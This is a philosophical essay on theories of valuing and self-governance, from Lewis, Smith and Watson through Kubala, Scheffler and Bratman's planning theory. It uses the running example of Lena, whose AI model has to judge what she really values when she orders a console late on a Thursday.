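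Ordinary usage gives Lewis a partial answer. Suppose Lena wants to want to save, but wishes she were more carefree and didn't have that second-order desire. We would naturally say that she values thrift and wishes she had other values. If valuing were a third-order desire, we would have to say that she already values being carefree. Second-order desire therefore fits the way people talk about changing their values, which is enough for Lewis if he only wants to say what the word "valuing" refers to.

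Treating valuing as a higher-order desire fits ordinary usage well, but that doesn't show that a person's values represent her own standpoint, so Watson's regress objection still applies. If Lena has a second-order desire in favour of saving and a third-order desire against it, an assistant meant to serve Lena herself has no reason to prefer the second-order desire just because English speakers call it her value.

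Gilbert Harman's *Desired Desires* (1993) raises a different doubt, based on his view that intentions refer to themselves. On this view, someone who intends to go home by bus intends that this very intention will lead her to take the bus. Harman points out that anyone who intends anything then has something very like a second-order volition, because she intends that one of her own motives be effective. If so, second-order volitions are much too common to distinguish persons from other creatures that act intentionally, which is what Frankfurt hoped they would do.

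Second-order volitions would also be poor guides to where Lena stands. On Harman's account, when she tells the assistant to order the console, she intends that her intention to buy it succeed, so she has a second-order volition in favour of the console as well as one in favour of saving. Lewis is less exposed to this argument than Frankfurt, because his formula concerns desires for desires, and an intention that one's intention succeed is not obviously a desire for a desire. Harman's account is open to dispute, but if it is right, a second-order attitude may involve no reflection, and so can't by itself distinguish a person's considered view from her impulse.

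### Smith's alternative: a belief about what one would desire

Smith thinks valuing is a belief about desires. He came to this view from a problem about moral judgements, which seem both to express beliefs and to be necessarily connected with motivation. But motivation requires desire, and beliefs and desires are separate states, so it is hard to see how they could be necessarily connected. This problem is close to Lewis's objection that a belief would not have to be a favourable attitude.

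In 1989 Smith applied his solution to judgements about what is right, and said that his theory did not compete with Lewis's more general theory of value. In *The Moral Problem* he extended the solution to valuing. On this view, to value something is to believe that one would desire it if one were fully rational. Being fully rational requires having all the relevant true beliefs and no false ones, and deliberating well. Suppose Lena believes that she would want to save if she were fully rational, but has no desire to save. She then falls short of a standard she accepts. Insofar as she is rational, she will come to want to save.

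Smith argues for the connection between judgement and motivation by considering deliberation. People deliberate in order to decide what to do, so it would be odd if they could conclude that an option was desirable and then ask why they should care. Adding a separate desire to do whatever is desirable does not solve the problem. If deliberation is to produce that desire, the desire must depend on a further judgement, perhaps that it is desirable to do what is desirable, and the same problem arises for that judgement. Smith concludes that an evaluative judgement must ordinarily bring a desire with it.

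He says "ordinarily" because of the cases of tiredness and despair that Stocker describes. Smith treats these as failures of rationality, in the sense that no such condition would interfere with a perfectly rational person's thinking. This partly answers Lewis's objection. The kind of belief Smith describes is favourable in that it commits a person to having a desire, but it does not guarantee that she has one. On Lewis's account, by contrast, anyone who values something has at least one relevant desire, the second-order one.

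Smith's standard is what Lena's fully rational self would want her to do as she actually is. In a 1995 paper he used a version of Watson's squash player to show why a person's actual condition matters. A calm and rational player would walk over and shake his opponent's hand. But the furious player might hit his opponent if he went near him, so his rational self would want him to leave the court at once. Similarly, a perfectly rational Lena might enjoy browsing consoles for an hour without buying one, and still want the actual, tired Lena to close the page.

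Peter Railton's account of a person's good appeals to a second-order desire, as Lewis's view does, but assigns it to an idealised version of the person, as Smith's does. Murphy (1999) quotes Railton's proposal that we consider what a person "would want himself to want" if he had full and vivid information about himself and his circumstances and made no errors of reasoning. Railton was describing what is good for someone, which may differ from what she now values. Lena could have no idea what her informed self would want for her.

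Smith's view also has to explain cases in which people care more about one thing than another without thinking it better. In *Verdictive Organization of Desire*, the author says he cares much more about philosophy than about painting or physics, but doesn't believe it is more worthwhile. He cites Frankfurt's similar remark that parents care more about their own children without believing them more valuable than other people's. Smith has a reasonable answer to the second example, because a mother can believe that she would still put her own child first if she were fully rational, without believing that her child is more valuable from an impartial point of view. The first example is harder for Smith, because someone who cares more about philosophy may have no opinion about what he would want under ideal conditions.

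In *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (2024), Smith says that he was wrong in the book about whether people can criticise one another's intrinsic desires by reasoning, and he looks for a better answer in an account of what agents are. But he says that he still accepts a dispositional theory of value similar to the book's. His retraction therefore concerns the grounds for criticising desires more than the basic idea of linking value to what people would want under suitable conditions.

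### When a desire is characteristic of someone

In *Desires…and Beliefs…of One's Own*, Sayre-McCord and Smith object that Frankfurt's hierarchy does not properly distinguish the desires that are actually a person's own from those that should be her own if she is to be free. An alcoholic may sincerely want not to be moved by her desire to get drunk. But that desire can still be a central part of who she is, and she might be disingenuous if she disowned it.

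Sayre-McCord and Smith's alternative relies on stability, which they explain first for beliefs. Beliefs vary in how confident a person is at a given moment and in how well that confidence would survive experience, new information and reflection. A mother may be equally confident that her son is a responsible supermarket employee and that the Sydney Swans are the strongest team in Australian Rules football. A few bad results would change her mind about the Swans, but hardly anything would change her mind about her son. Her belief about her son is therefore characteristic of her, and in that sense her own, even if it is wishful thinking. Sayre-McCord and Smith treat desires the same way, so a desire's stability matters as well as its strength.

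On this test, Lena's desire for the console may have a better claim than her desire to save. If she has wanted the latest gadget every autumn since she was fifteen, that desire is characteristic of her, whatever she thinks of it. Her desire for the course is perhaps three months old, and she might lose it after reading a dull prospectus. An assistant with access to her order history could establish this more easily than what she values.

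That would tell the assistant what Lena is like, but not what she judges worth doing. Sayre-McCord and Smith separate these questions. They allow that the hierarchy may capture which desires a person willingly owns, but they agree with Watson that autonomy requires a judgement about what is worth doing. Their view therefore gives the assistant a reason not to tell Lena that her love of gadgets "isn't really her", which would probably be false and would certainly annoy her. But it doesn't imply that the assistant serves her by giving her more of what she has always bought.

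### What Lena values on the different accounts

In the simplest version of Thursday night, Lena wants her desire to save to be the one that moves her, and she believes that she would want herself to save if she were rested and had the facts right. Lewis and Smith would both say that she values saving for the course more than buying the console, Lewis because of her second-order desire and Smith because of her belief. An assistant with good evidence of both the desire and the belief doesn't need to choose between the two accounts.

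Their answers differ if she has one of these attitudes without the other. Suppose Lena has thought about her weeknight rule and no longer sees any point in it, but still wishes, from a habit picked up from her parents, that she never wanted anything after dark. Lewis's account implies that she still values restraint, at least if her wish is intrinsic. Smith's implies that she doesn't, which seems the better answer for the same reason as in the case of the man who changed his mind about his attraction.

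A long spell of low mood could make the two accounts disagree in the opposite direction. Lena might believe that she would want the course if she were well, yet neither want it nor wish that she did. On Lewis's account, she has temporarily stopped valuing it, because the mood has removed both her desire for the course and her desire to want it. On Smith's account, she still values it, though valuing it doesn't motivate her. If she says, "I know I'd want this if I were myself", Smith's account makes better sense of her remark.

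On Smith's account, Lena's values depend on what she believes, not on what anyone else believes about her. The account still creates a temptation for an assistant to serve its own view of what a fully rational Lena would want. For example, the assistant might learn that employers no longer recognise the course's certificate. Lena might well not want it if she knew, but she values it until she hears the news, and the assistant can simply tell her.

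The accounts also lead to different questions for her on Thursday. An assistant following Lewis would ask whether she wishes she didn't want the console. One following Smith would ask what she would want herself to do tonight if she had slept well and checked her savings. Smith's question is probably easier for someone who rarely thinks about her own desires, but it requires her to imagine being in a different state of mind, which she may find hard late on a Thursday.

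## Whether valuing is a judgement about what is good

On Watson's 1975 account, Lena values the course if she thinks it is worth taking, and on Smith's later account, she values it if she thinks she would want it if she were fully rational. But people think highly of many things that play no part in their lives, such as opera or marathon running. If valuing takes more than a good opinion, an assistant that asks Lena what she thinks best may learn little about what she values.

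Watson himself later admitted, in *Free Action and Free Will* (1987), that his earlier work "conflates valuing with judging good". His reason was that "judging good has no invariable connection with motivation" (both passages are quoted in Kubala (2017), *Valuing and Believing Valuable*). In 1975 he had held that to think something good is already to want it to some degree. If a person can judge something good without being motivated by it, then either valuing a thing need not motivate her, or valuing it is more than judging it good. Watson drew the second conclusion.

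### Embracing what one does not judge best

Watson also came to allow that a person may fully embrace a course of action that she does not judge best. Suppose Lena has set aside a Saturday to study for the course's entrance test, and her friends invite her to the coast. She thinks studying would be the better use of the day, but she goes anyway and enjoys it without regret. By the 1975 definition, her judgement and her motivation conflict, so she acts less than freely, for much the same reason as the kleptomaniac. But unlike the kleptomaniac, who is at odds with his desire to steal, Lena is happy with her desire to spend the day by the sea.

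Lena shows weakness against judgement only in the thin sense that she judges another option better. The word "weakness" suggests that she lost a struggle, but she never had one. So on Thursday night an assistant can't conclude that she is divided just because she says the money would be better spent on the course. "I know it's silly, and I can't wait" expresses the same judgement as "I know it's silly, and I wish I could stop", but only the second is a request for help.

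A defender of the 1975 account could reply that Lena has changed her mind. Once she counts the company of her friends, she may judge that the coast is best, whatever she says about studying. That will often be true, but insisting on it in every case would make it impossible by definition to embrace anything except what one judges best.

Lena presumably thinks a day at the coast is worth having, just less so than a day of study. Her case shows that someone can value something without judging it best, but it leaves open whether she could value something she thought had no worth.

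### Judging something good without valuing it

People also judge things good without valuing them. Kubala borrows an example from the philosopher Sigrún Svavarsdóttir, who points out that someone can judge the Icelandic sagas valuable without being emotionally and motivationally invested in them. This person need not be irrational or half-hearted, because she has limited time and feeling to give to all the things she can judge valuable.

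Samuel Scheffler built this difference into a definition. As Kubala sets it out, a person values something for its own sake only if she meets four conditions:

1. She believes that it is good, valuable or worthy.
2. She is susceptible to a range of emotions about it, which vary with the context.
3. She is disposed to experience these emotions as merited or appropriate.
4. She is disposed to treat certain considerations about it as reasons for action when she deliberates.

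An opera lover who meets all four conditions thinks opera worthwhile, is ecstatic at the end of Wagner's *Götterdämmerung*, and is disappointed when bad weather forces the company to cancel. She also makes room for opera when she plans her week. The condition about appropriate emotions is meant to exclude people who are conflicted about their feelings, such as someone who is moved to tears in the third act and embarrassed by it.

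Mitchell-Yellin (2015), in *Aligning with the Good*, describes a case that meets only the condition about belief. He judges that an ascetic life of meditation on a mountaintop is worthwhile, but it isn't for him, and he has no motivation to take it up. He isn't particularly sad to be missing it, and he finds his lack of sadness appropriate.

Scheffler's other conditions concern what a person is disposed to feel and do, so someone can meet them while feeling nothing. This seems to give a sensible answer about Lena's low mood, on which Lewis and Smith disagreed, because whether she still values the course depends on how deep the change goes. If she would ordinarily be upset to miss the enrolment date, she still values the course during a flat week in November. If the low mood lasts two years, it becomes harder to say that she still has that disposition.

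### Valuing without believing valuable

Kubala thinks that a person can value something without believing that it is good. His example is Rafael, who has a low opinion of professional sport. He thinks athletes earn too much for the good they do, fans invent rivalries that sometimes turn violent, and spectators mostly waste their time. Then he lives in Munich during the 2008 European football championship and gets caught up in the excitement. He watches matches in pubs, learns about the German players and discusses football with his friends. He is frustrated when Spain score in the final and disappointed when Germany lose, and he isn't ashamed of either feeling.

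At first Rafael doesn't notice that his attitude has changed, a stage Kubala calls Ignorance. An objector could say that Rafael is already disposed to believe that football is valuable but hasn't yet formed the belief. Kubala replies that the only grounds for crediting him with this disposition are his new emotions and habits, so these must come first in the explanation. This doesn't follow, because the disposition could still explain the emotions and habits, just as flu explains the fever and cough that may be a doctor's only grounds for diagnosing it.

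Kubala has a stronger example in the stage he calls Denial. Someone points out to Rafael how much football has come to matter to him and asks whether following it is a worthy pursuit, and he still says no. Perhaps he values only the "buzz" of the tournament, which he could consistently call valuable because it brings people together. Kubala proposes testing this by seeing what Rafael does after the tournament. If he keeps watching matches and caring about the results, he values football itself. A similar test would help with Lena's console. An assistant could notice whether she still talks about it in January, after the autumn advertising has stopped.

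Kubala's other example is a trashy television show. He would be upset if the network cancelled it, and he would think his sadness appropriate, but he can't name anything valuable about it. He considers whether he values it only as a way to relax. If so, he would give it up without a sense of loss as soon as he found another. He admits that other trashy shows would probably be more enjoyable or more relaxing, but he wants to watch this one.

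One could object that harmless enjoyment is worth something, so Kubala and Rafael have denied only that their pastimes are important. Kubala discusses a narrower suggestion, that the show has personal value, like a tattered doll from one's childhood. He answers that nobody else can have his relation to the doll, whereas anyone could become attached to the show as he has. This answer covers sentimental value but not ordinary enjoyment. Watson counted enjoyment among the things people value, and Rafael might well agree that he would rather have had those evenings in the pub than not.

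Even so, Kubala's examples count against the 1975 definition. Rafael would never name football in a cool moment as part of what makes a life good, but it would be strange to tell him that he therefore doesn't value it.

Killmister, in *The Woody Allen Puzzle*, describes people who willingly act on attitudes they think are unreasonable. Sally knows that planes are far safer than cars and drives happily every day, yet she treats her fear of flying as decisive when she plans a holiday. She may only want to avoid a miserable flight, or she may see the fear as an important part of who she is and feel that overriding it would be untrue to herself. Killmister concludes that a person can endorse an attitude as a reason for action without endorsing it as reasonable, and that Sally is more autonomous in the first respect than in the second.

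Rafael differs from Sally because he thinks his disappointment is warranted, whereas she thinks her fear is unfounded. Neither is mistaken about the facts, so sending Sally accident statistics would not help her. An assistant could ask whether she would like to get over the fear, since people who merely put up with a fear will often say yes.

### What one cares about

Watson's later work leaves more room for attachments like Rafael's. In an essay on Frankfurt for the collection *Contours of Agency* (2002), he discussed volitional necessity, Frankfurt's term for how what a person cares about can make some actions unthinkable for her and others unavoidable. A standard example is a parent who cannot bring herself to abandon her child. According to Perring's 2008 review of *Agency and Answerability*, a volume of Watson's essays, Watson ends by distinguishing among what a person cares about, what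 she values or endorses as a project, principle or end, and sources of motivation whose force does not depend on her caring or endorsement.

The 1975 division put Rafael's enthusiasm for football in the same category as hunger and the kleptomaniac's urges. Under the later division, he cares about football without endorsing it as an end, and we don't have to pretend that his enthusiasm overpowers him.

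Perring adds that these motives can diverge in various ways, causing many kinds of inner struggle. Suppose Lena endorses the course as an end, but an advertisement has given her a craving for the console. If she gives in, she may feel on Friday that something got the better of her. Now suppose she wants the console because her brother has moved abroad and they used to play together every Thursday. She cares about those evenings, so she loses something that matters to her whichever she chooses. Her order would be the same in both cases, and in both she might judge that the course is the better use of the money.

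In his reply to the essay, Frankfurt complained that Watson's picture of human agency was still too evaluative, because people do not always need to evaluate or measure their desires. This is a fair complaint about the 1975 account. A father who gets up early to play with his children before school has not usually weighed whether it is the best use of his morning. Perring doubts that Watson is committed to such an intellectual view of action, and the complaint seems weaker against a scheme that treats caring as a motive in its own right. The remaining dispute is whether judgements of worth are needed at all to say where a person stands.

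Chandra Sripada argues that valuing is not a judgement about what is good. His argument concerns the deep self, the part of a person's psychology that an action must express for her to be morally responsible for it. Most theorists, he says, have built the deep self out of rationally formed evaluative judgements, but he builds it out of cares, which he identifies by their distinctive role in a person's psychology. He claims that this explains how people can be responsible for spontaneous, out-of-character and weak-willed actions, which was hard to explain on earlier theories.

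McConnell, in *Is Addiction an Expression of One's Deep Self?*, argues that the account may be right about Frankfurt's willing and unwilling addicts but is wrong about real ones, because it implies that people struggling to recover are morally responsible for their relapses. Presumably it implies this because a real relapse often involves something the person cares about, such as the company of old friends.

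Replacing judgements with cares as the measure of where someone stands raises a further difficulty. A person can disown a care and still have it, just as she can with a desire, but she cannot disown a judgement of worth and still hold it. For example, a woman may coherently say that she still cares what her former husband thinks of her and wishes she didn't. An account that drops judgement altogether therefore gives up the main advantage that Watson's account had over the desire hierarchy.

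### Judgements that a person has made her own

Mitchell-Yellin keeps the judgement of worth but adds attachment. He says a person has an evaluative commitment to something when she values it in Scheffler's sense and does not merely judge it valuable. Every evaluative commitment includes a judgement of worth, but people judge many things worthwhile without being committed to them. He proposes that a person's standpoint consists of the judgements that belong to her commitments. He judges both academic philosophy and the ascetic life worthwhile, but only the first judgement is part of his standpoint, because philosophy is the life he values.

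He has also described evaluative commitments as ends that a person ranks by their worth. The basic judgements take the form "this is worthwhile", and judgements that one thing is more worthwhile than another depend on the ranking. On this view, Lena's Saturday at the coast comes from one of her own ends, time with her friends, even though she didn't judge the trip best. Some difficulty remains because she chose the option she ranked lower, but the theory no longer groups her with the kleptomaniac.

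Mitchell-Yellin responds to Bratman's objection that judgements of value are supposed to be correct for everyone and so fit badly with the personal commitments that shape a life. He argues that judging a life worthwhile commits a person to thinking that others should respect it, but not that they should live it. Lena can be devoted to her course without thinking that her sister ought to enrol. His earlier paper, *In Defense of the Platonic Model* (2014), defends Watson against Sarah Buss, who argued that theories of this type fail to distinguish autonomous action from action in general, lead to a vicious regress, and count the wrong actions as autonomous.

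On motivation, Mitchell-Yellin is closer to Watson's 1975 view than to his 1987 view. He holds that judging something worthwhile may always motivate a person to some extent, though perhaps only to respect and protect it. For example, he would mind if a government outlawed the ascetic life. Commitments add the motivation to pursue what one values. The claim about judgements may be too strong, because someone in deep despair might make no effort to protect anything. But Mitchell-Yellin can give it up without much damage to his account, since on that account commitment makes a judgement part of a person's standpoint.

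Rafael is a harder problem for Mitchell-Yellin, who adopts Scheffler's condition about belief. That condition excludes football from Rafael's standpoint, however long he has followed it. An assistant that relied on the standpoint alone would treat his match tickets like any other impulse purchase. The natural remedy is to combine the restatement with Watson's later distinction. A person stands for the ends that she judges worthwhile and has made her own in feeling and action, but she may also care about things that she would not defend. Those things are also hers, and anyone who means to serve her should give them some weight.

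This combination is the version of Watson's view that holds up best against the objections. It gives up the claim that to value something is simply to judge it good, but keeps the claim that nobody can stand for an end she judges worthless. It is also less decisive than the original, because it doesn't determine which should take priority when what Lena cares about conflicts with an end she stands for, as in the case of her brother.

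### If Lena thinks saving wise but cares little for it

Suppose Lena would say at any calm moment that saving is wise, but she has no enthusiasm for it. On the 1975 account, saving is among her values unless she never feels any inclination to do it, and the order for the console probably conflicts with those values. On the restated view, she has made an evaluative judgement about saving without an evaluative commitment to it, as Mitchell-Yellin has about meditation on a mountaintop. On this view, an assistant that questioned the order on the grounds that she really stands for saving would be wrong about her.

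However, Scheffler's conditions apply to things that people value for their own sake, and Lena is saving to take a course. Few people have feelings about a monthly transfer of $400. Her saving meets Kubala's test for valuing something only as a means, since she would presumably stop without any sense of loss if an aunt offered to pay the fees. Her indifference to saving therefore shows very little, and what matters is how she feels about the course.

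If she would be miserable to miss the enrolment date and has already started on the reading list, she is committed to the course, and saving matters to her because the course does. If she is indifferent to the course as well, and thinks of it as something a sensible person would do, she only has a good opinion of it. Her messages may contain some evidence either way, such as whether she mentions the course unprompted. An assistant should be careful with this evidence, because some people write flatly about everything they love.

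It could also ask her. Almost anyone will say yes to "Do you think it's wise to save?", so her answer would reveal little beyond a judgement most people share. "Would you be sorry to miss the course?" is a better question, because she could think the course an excellent idea and still find that she wouldn't be sorry to miss it.

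## Bratman's account of plans and self-governing policies

In September Lena decided to take the course, arranged to save $400 a month and set herself a rule about weeknight spending. On Watson's account, such decisions matter mainly as evidence of what she values. Bratman thinks they help settle where she stands, because people use plans and policies to organise their lives over months and years.

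Bratman's account grew out of the theory of intention he published in 1987 as *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*. In *Reflection, Planning, and Temporally Extended Agency* (2000), he lists three features of adult human beings that a theory of action has to mention. They reflect on their motives, form plans and policies in advance, and see themselves as lasting through time and able to start, develop and finish a project. Frankfurt's hierarchy deals with reflection, and Bratman adds planning and persistence to explain why some of a person's reflective attitudes have more authority than others.

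### Intentions as parts of partial plans

People often want things they know they can't have together. Lena can want to spend Saturday at the coast and also to spend it studying, but she can't sensibly intend both. On Bratman's theory, an intention settles what she will do, and she then fits the rest of her plans around it.

In *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, Bratman gives the example of a plan to visit his sister in Boston next month. Given this plan, he has to work out how to get there, so he starts thinking about airline tickets. He also stops considering some options, such as a ticket to Paris instead. He leaves open how he will get from the airport to his sister's house, because he trusts himself to settle that later. Human plans are typically partial in this way, because people have limited time and attention for working out details in advance and often do better to wait for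 more information.

Lena's September plan works similarly. It poses a problem of means, how to find $400 a month, which she solves by cooking at home and cancelling two subscriptions. It filters out options that don't fit, so when a friend suggests a $900 holiday, she doesn't weigh it against the course from scratch. It also has gaps, since she hasn't decided which evening class to join or whether she will need a new laptop.

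A plan can serve this purpose only if the person doesn't readily reconsider it. If Lena reconsidered the course every payday, she couldn't count on having the money by the enrolment date. In *Personal Rules and Rational Willpower*, Bratman (2005) suggests that people should judge general habits of reconsidering plans by how well those habits serve their ends, then apply the best habits to particular cases. He expects this to favour leaving plans alone by default. He thinks that even when someone does reconsider, there is a presumption in favour of her plan unless she distrusts the way she made it. This presumption puts the burden of proof on the case for changing the plan, but doesn't add a reason to carry it out.

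Lena's September plan therefore has a standing in November that Frankfurt's 1971 paper did not give her September volition. An assistant can presume the plan is still in force until it has some sign that she has dropped it. But the console order may be such a sign, and the presumption doesn't settle whether it is.

*Plans, Planning, and Intention* (2026) disputes Bratman's claims that forming an intention ends deliberation and comes before planning, and that it shifts a person's reasoning from ends to means. The criticism comes from reinforcement learning, an influential computational approach in cognitive science in which an agent makes choices, observes the outcomes and learns from any mismatch with its predictions. Such an agent has no obvious point at which it must stop evaluating its ends. Lena too may find out how much she wants the course partly by starting to prepare for it. But Bratman's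 account of authority requires only that people have good reason not to keep every question open, which could be true even if their brains never stop revising their estimates.

### The norms of planning

Bratman holds that planning is subject to norms of rationality that don't apply to mere wanting. Consistency requires that a person be able, as far as she knows, to carry out all her intentions together. *Précis of Michael E. Bratman, Planning, Time, and Self-Governance* also lists agglomerativity, which requires that she be able to rationally combine her separate intentions into one larger intention. Suppose Lena intends to put her whole December bonus towards the course and also to spend it all on presents. She could do either, but she can't rationally intend both.

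Means–end coherence requires a person to settle on the means she thinks necessary for her ends in time to use them. If she intends to enrol and knows that the form must arrive by Friday, but never forms an intention to send it, she is incoherent. Someone who would merely like to learn Greek one day isn't incoherent if she does nothing about it. Stability requires a person not to keep reconsidering or dropping her plans when she has learned nothing new.

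These norms are useful, since people who follow them waste less effort and can rely on one another. But their general usefulness doesn't explain why someone should follow one when breaking it would do no harm. Niko Kolodny has suggested that caring about coherence for its own sake would be caring about "psychic tidiness".

Bratman's *Rational Planning Agency* (2017) answers that the norms track conditions of a planning agent's self-governance. Brunero's *Ambivalence, Incoherence, and Self-Governance* sets out the argument before objecting to it. A person can govern herself only if there is a place where she stands, and if her intentions are inconsistent or incoherent, there isn't one. So her reasons to govern herself are also reasons to keep her plans in order. In a 2018 interview with Stanford News, Bratman said more simply that fitting plans together is part of having "unified thinking"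 about what one is doing.

If Lena intended both to spend her savings on the console and to pay the course fee from them, an assistant would have no single plan to serve. It would probably do better to point out the conflict than to guess which intention she would give up.

### Policies about what to count as a reason

A policy is a general intention that covers a recurring kind of situation. Lena's $100 rule for weeknights is a policy about what to do. A self-governing policy, in Bratman's sense, is about which considerations to treat as reasons when deliberating and how much weight to give them.

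Millgram (2013), in *Segmented Agency*, illustrates the idea with a university department that is hiring. The recruitment committee might decide to weigh a candidate's field heavily, to use affirmative action considerations only as a tie-breaker and to ignore the candidate's rank. These decisions determine how the committee will reason about whoever applies, without settling whom it will hire.

Lena could have a similar policy about shopping. Suppose that, on her own scale, buying the console would give her enjoyment worth 6 and set the course back by 5. (These figures, like the others here, are invented.) If she gives both full weight, she buys the console, because 6 is more than 5. But suppose she has noticed that everything in online shops appeals to her at eleven at night, and has adopted a policy of halving the weight of enjoyment when she decides late. The enjoyment then counts for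 0.5 × 6 = 3, which is less than 5, so she doesn't buy the console. Any weight below five-sixths would have the same result.

This isn't the same policy as her $100 rule, though both tell against the console on Thursday night. The difference appears with other purchases:

| Purchase | Enjoyment | Cost to the course | The $100 weeknight rule | Half weight late at night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $650 console, late Thursday | 6 | 5 | Don't buy | 3 against 5: don't buy |
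| $650 console, Saturday afternoon | 6 | 5 | No objection | 6 against 5: buy |
| $260 second-hand console, late Thursday | 6 | 2 | Don't buy | 3 against 2: buy |
| $90 game, late Thursday | 1 | 0.7 | No objection | 0.5 against 0.7: don't buy |

Lena may have adopted the $100 rule because it is easier to apply than the half-weight policy when she is tired. If so, the rule is a rough substitute for what she cares about, and an assistant that knew only the rule would turn down a second-hand console she would be glad to have. Knowing why she adopted the rule would help the assistant more than knowing the exact limit.

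Self-governing policies do not have to assign weights. Millgram points out that a person could rank one kind of reason above another absolutely, which no set of weights can represent. Lena might let enjoyment decide only between options that are equally good for the course. She might also give no weight to a desire that an advertisement has just given her.

Millgram also lists the conditions that Bratman places on the policies that settle where a person stands. The policy must actually guide her deliberation and choices, not just happen to match them. Its content must reflect what it really does. A writer's policy of never starting until he has sharpened his pencils, made coffee and reorganised his filing system fails this condition, because its real function is to put off writing. She must not hold the policy merely because holding it is expedient, for example because somebody is paying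 her to. The policy must also support its own role in her thinking. She must also be satisfied with it, which for Bratman means that it doesn't conflict with her other self-governing policies. If Lena also had a policy of giving late-night impulses extra weight, because she thought she was too cautious by day, neither policy would settle where she stands.

### Why such policies speak for the agent

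*Planning Agency, Autonomous Agency* (2009) starts from the observation that some human actions seem to be directed by the agent herself, and not merely the result of earlier causes. Bratman wants to explain this without imagining a little person inside her head directing her actions, so he looks for attitudes that have agential authority, meaning the standing to speak for her and not merely move her to act.

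His explanation draws on John Locke, who argued in the seventeenth century that memory makes someone the same person as an earlier self. Later philosophers in this tradition have counted other psychological links, including the one between forming an intention and carrying it out. In September Lena intended to enrol later by acting on the decision she was then making. When she sends off the form, she will be acting on that decision, so her intentions at the two times refer to each other. A craving for chocolate in September and another in November may be exactly alike without being connected in this way.

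Self-governing policies connect more of a person's life than most single intentions do. Suppose that for years Lena has given a lot of weight to learning new skills. That policy led her to choose the course, and before that to take up pottery and change jobs. Millgram describes such policies as a sort of spine running through a person's agency over time. For Bratman, an attitude that helps hold her life together in this way has a strong claim to speak for her.

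A plan can't speak for a person merely because it helps to hold her life together. Hinchman (2017), in *What on Earth Was I Thinking*, mentions an unwilling addict who makes plans and can have stable intentions, although his actions aren't fully attributable to him. Such a man might organise his whole week around getting the drug. Bratman can reply that the content of a policy matters too. The addict plans where and when to buy, but his plans don't include treating his craving as a good reason to buy. He may refuse to count it as a reason whenever he deliberates, even on days when it moves him. As Millgram reconstructs the argument, self-governing policies speak for a person both because they help to make her one person over time and because, through them, she endorses some of her motives and rejects others.

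Bratman claims to have described only one way a person can govern herself. He allows that other attitudes, such as ideals, might play a similar role. If Lena has never adopted anything she would recognise as a policy but has long tried to live up to the example of a hard-working grandmother, that ideal might organise her deliberation as well as a policy would.

### What value judgements leave open

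Watson could accept much of this and still say that Lena's judgements about what is worthwhile settle where she stands, and that her policies only help her act on those judgements. Bratman's main argument against this is that value judgements often leave several choices open. Someone driving to San Francisco from the south may judge neither Highway 101 nor Highway 280 better, so she decides on one and takes it. Value judgements can also leave open choices that shape a whole life.

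Jean-Paul Sartre described a young man during the Second World War who had to choose between staying with his mother and joining the Free French. In Bratman's version, the young man sees value in both and can't rank them on a common scale. Thinking harder about their value may not give him an answer, but he has to do something. If he stays and organises his life around his mother's needs, his commitment settles a question that his judgement left open.

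Suppose Lena and her sister agree on every question of value. Both think that learning, friendship and leisure are worthwhile, and that there is no single correct balance among them. When they plan their weeks, Lena gives a great deal of weight to learning and her sister gives more to friends, but neither thinks the other is mistaken. Since they stand for different things despite agreeing about what is good, what a person stands for must depend on more than her value judgements.

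By adopting a policy, Lena stops treating the question of whether to study as open, which is why it makes sense for her to buy textbooks and turn down other plans. A stronger desire to learn could settle the choice on a given evening, but if its strength varied, she might study one week and give up the next. A steady desire would do better, though she could still regard the question as open each time it came up.

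Watson might also say that she judges learning to be best for her, though not for everyone. But she may think so only because she has already committed herself to it. After a year with his mother, Sartre's young man might sincerely say that staying was the right life for him. That judgement would result from his commitment, so it couldn't have settled his original choice.

The argument shows that judgements of value aren't always enough to determine a person's standpoint, but not that a policy could determine it without them, since the young man thinks both of his options are worth choosing. If he thought staying with his mother was worthless, his judgement would already settle the choice, with no need for a further commitment. The argument is strongest for large choices among good things, such as the course, and weaker for the console, which Lena may already judge to be the worse use of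 her money.

### Valuing as a policy

Bratman's view of valuing follows from this. He says a person can recognise many goods but give only some of them a place in her practical reasoning. In the basic case, she values something when she has a policy of treating it as a justifying consideration in the practical reasoning that leads her to act. Someone who judges the Icelandic sagas valuable but never gives them a place in her plans has no such policy, so she doesn't value them.

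In *Valuing and the Will*, Bratman (2000) developed this view with a method from Paul Grice, who imagined building increasingly complex creatures to see what each new capacity was for. A creature with many desires and no settled way of weighing them might save hard one week and spend everything the next. If it could adopt policies about what to give weight to, it could keep a project going, and those policies would do much of what people expect values to do.

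The account handles the case of Rafael, the football fan who thinks poorly of professional sport, well. If he regularly treats a match as a reason to rearrange his evening, and would go on doing so, he has something like a policy in favour of football, whatever he thinks of its worth. Millgram notes that a person can act on such a policy without being conscious of it. An assistant could therefore learn what Rafael values from how he makes plans, including plans he has never explained.

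Bratman's definition is close to the fourth of Scheffler's conditions, the disposition to treat certain considerations as reasons, but it leaves out the emotions. Suppose a woman subscribes to the opera every year and plans her travel around it, but has never enjoyed an evening there and wouldn't mind if the company closed. On Bratman's definition she seems to value opera, but most people would say she only has a habit of going. Bratman describes the policy only as a basic case of valuing, so he could add a condition about feeling, but then the policy alone would not be enough for valuing in the ordinary sense.

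The definition also needs adjusting for passing preferences. Late on Thursday Lena may give the console extra weight just this once. Bratman treats such a preference as a singular commitment, an intention about her present reasoning only. He thinks a general policy has a stronger claim to agential authority because it organises many evenings rather than one. He uses this contrast to argue that it can be rational to keep to one glass of wine at dinner when a second looks better.

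### Hierarchy without the regress

*Bratman, Autonomy, and Self-Governance* (De Mello Ribeiro, 2022) places Bratman's model of self-governance among hierarchical accounts of autonomy. This is fair, because self-governing policies concern a person's own motives and reasoning. As Millgram describes the view, Lena identifies with her desire to save if she has a policy of giving that desire a certain role in her deliberation, such as setting an end for her to pursue.

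A self-governing policy requires that saving count as a reason when she decides what to do, whereas a second-order volition would be satisfied even if the desire to save drove her like a compulsion, without her thinking about it. The policy is also a kind of intention, so norms of consistency and stability apply to it. A person can have conflicting second-order desires without being irrational, but she can't rationally keep two policies she knows to be incompatible.

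Watson objected that people usually deliberate about what to do, not about their own desires. Bratman's account can allow for this. When Lena applies her half-weight policy, she thinks about the fun she would have and the fees she has to pay. The policy affects how much each counts without having to come up in her thoughts, just as a committee can follow its rules of procedure without discussing them.

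The regress objection was that a second-order desire is another desire that itself needs backing. Bratman accepts that a desire gains no special authority from being higher in a hierarchy. On his account, a self-governing policy has authority because it helps organise a person's life over time. It doesn't need a further policy to endorse it, and Lena doesn't need to step back from her policies and choose among them. Taking a stand consists of having policies that play this role and being satisfied with them.

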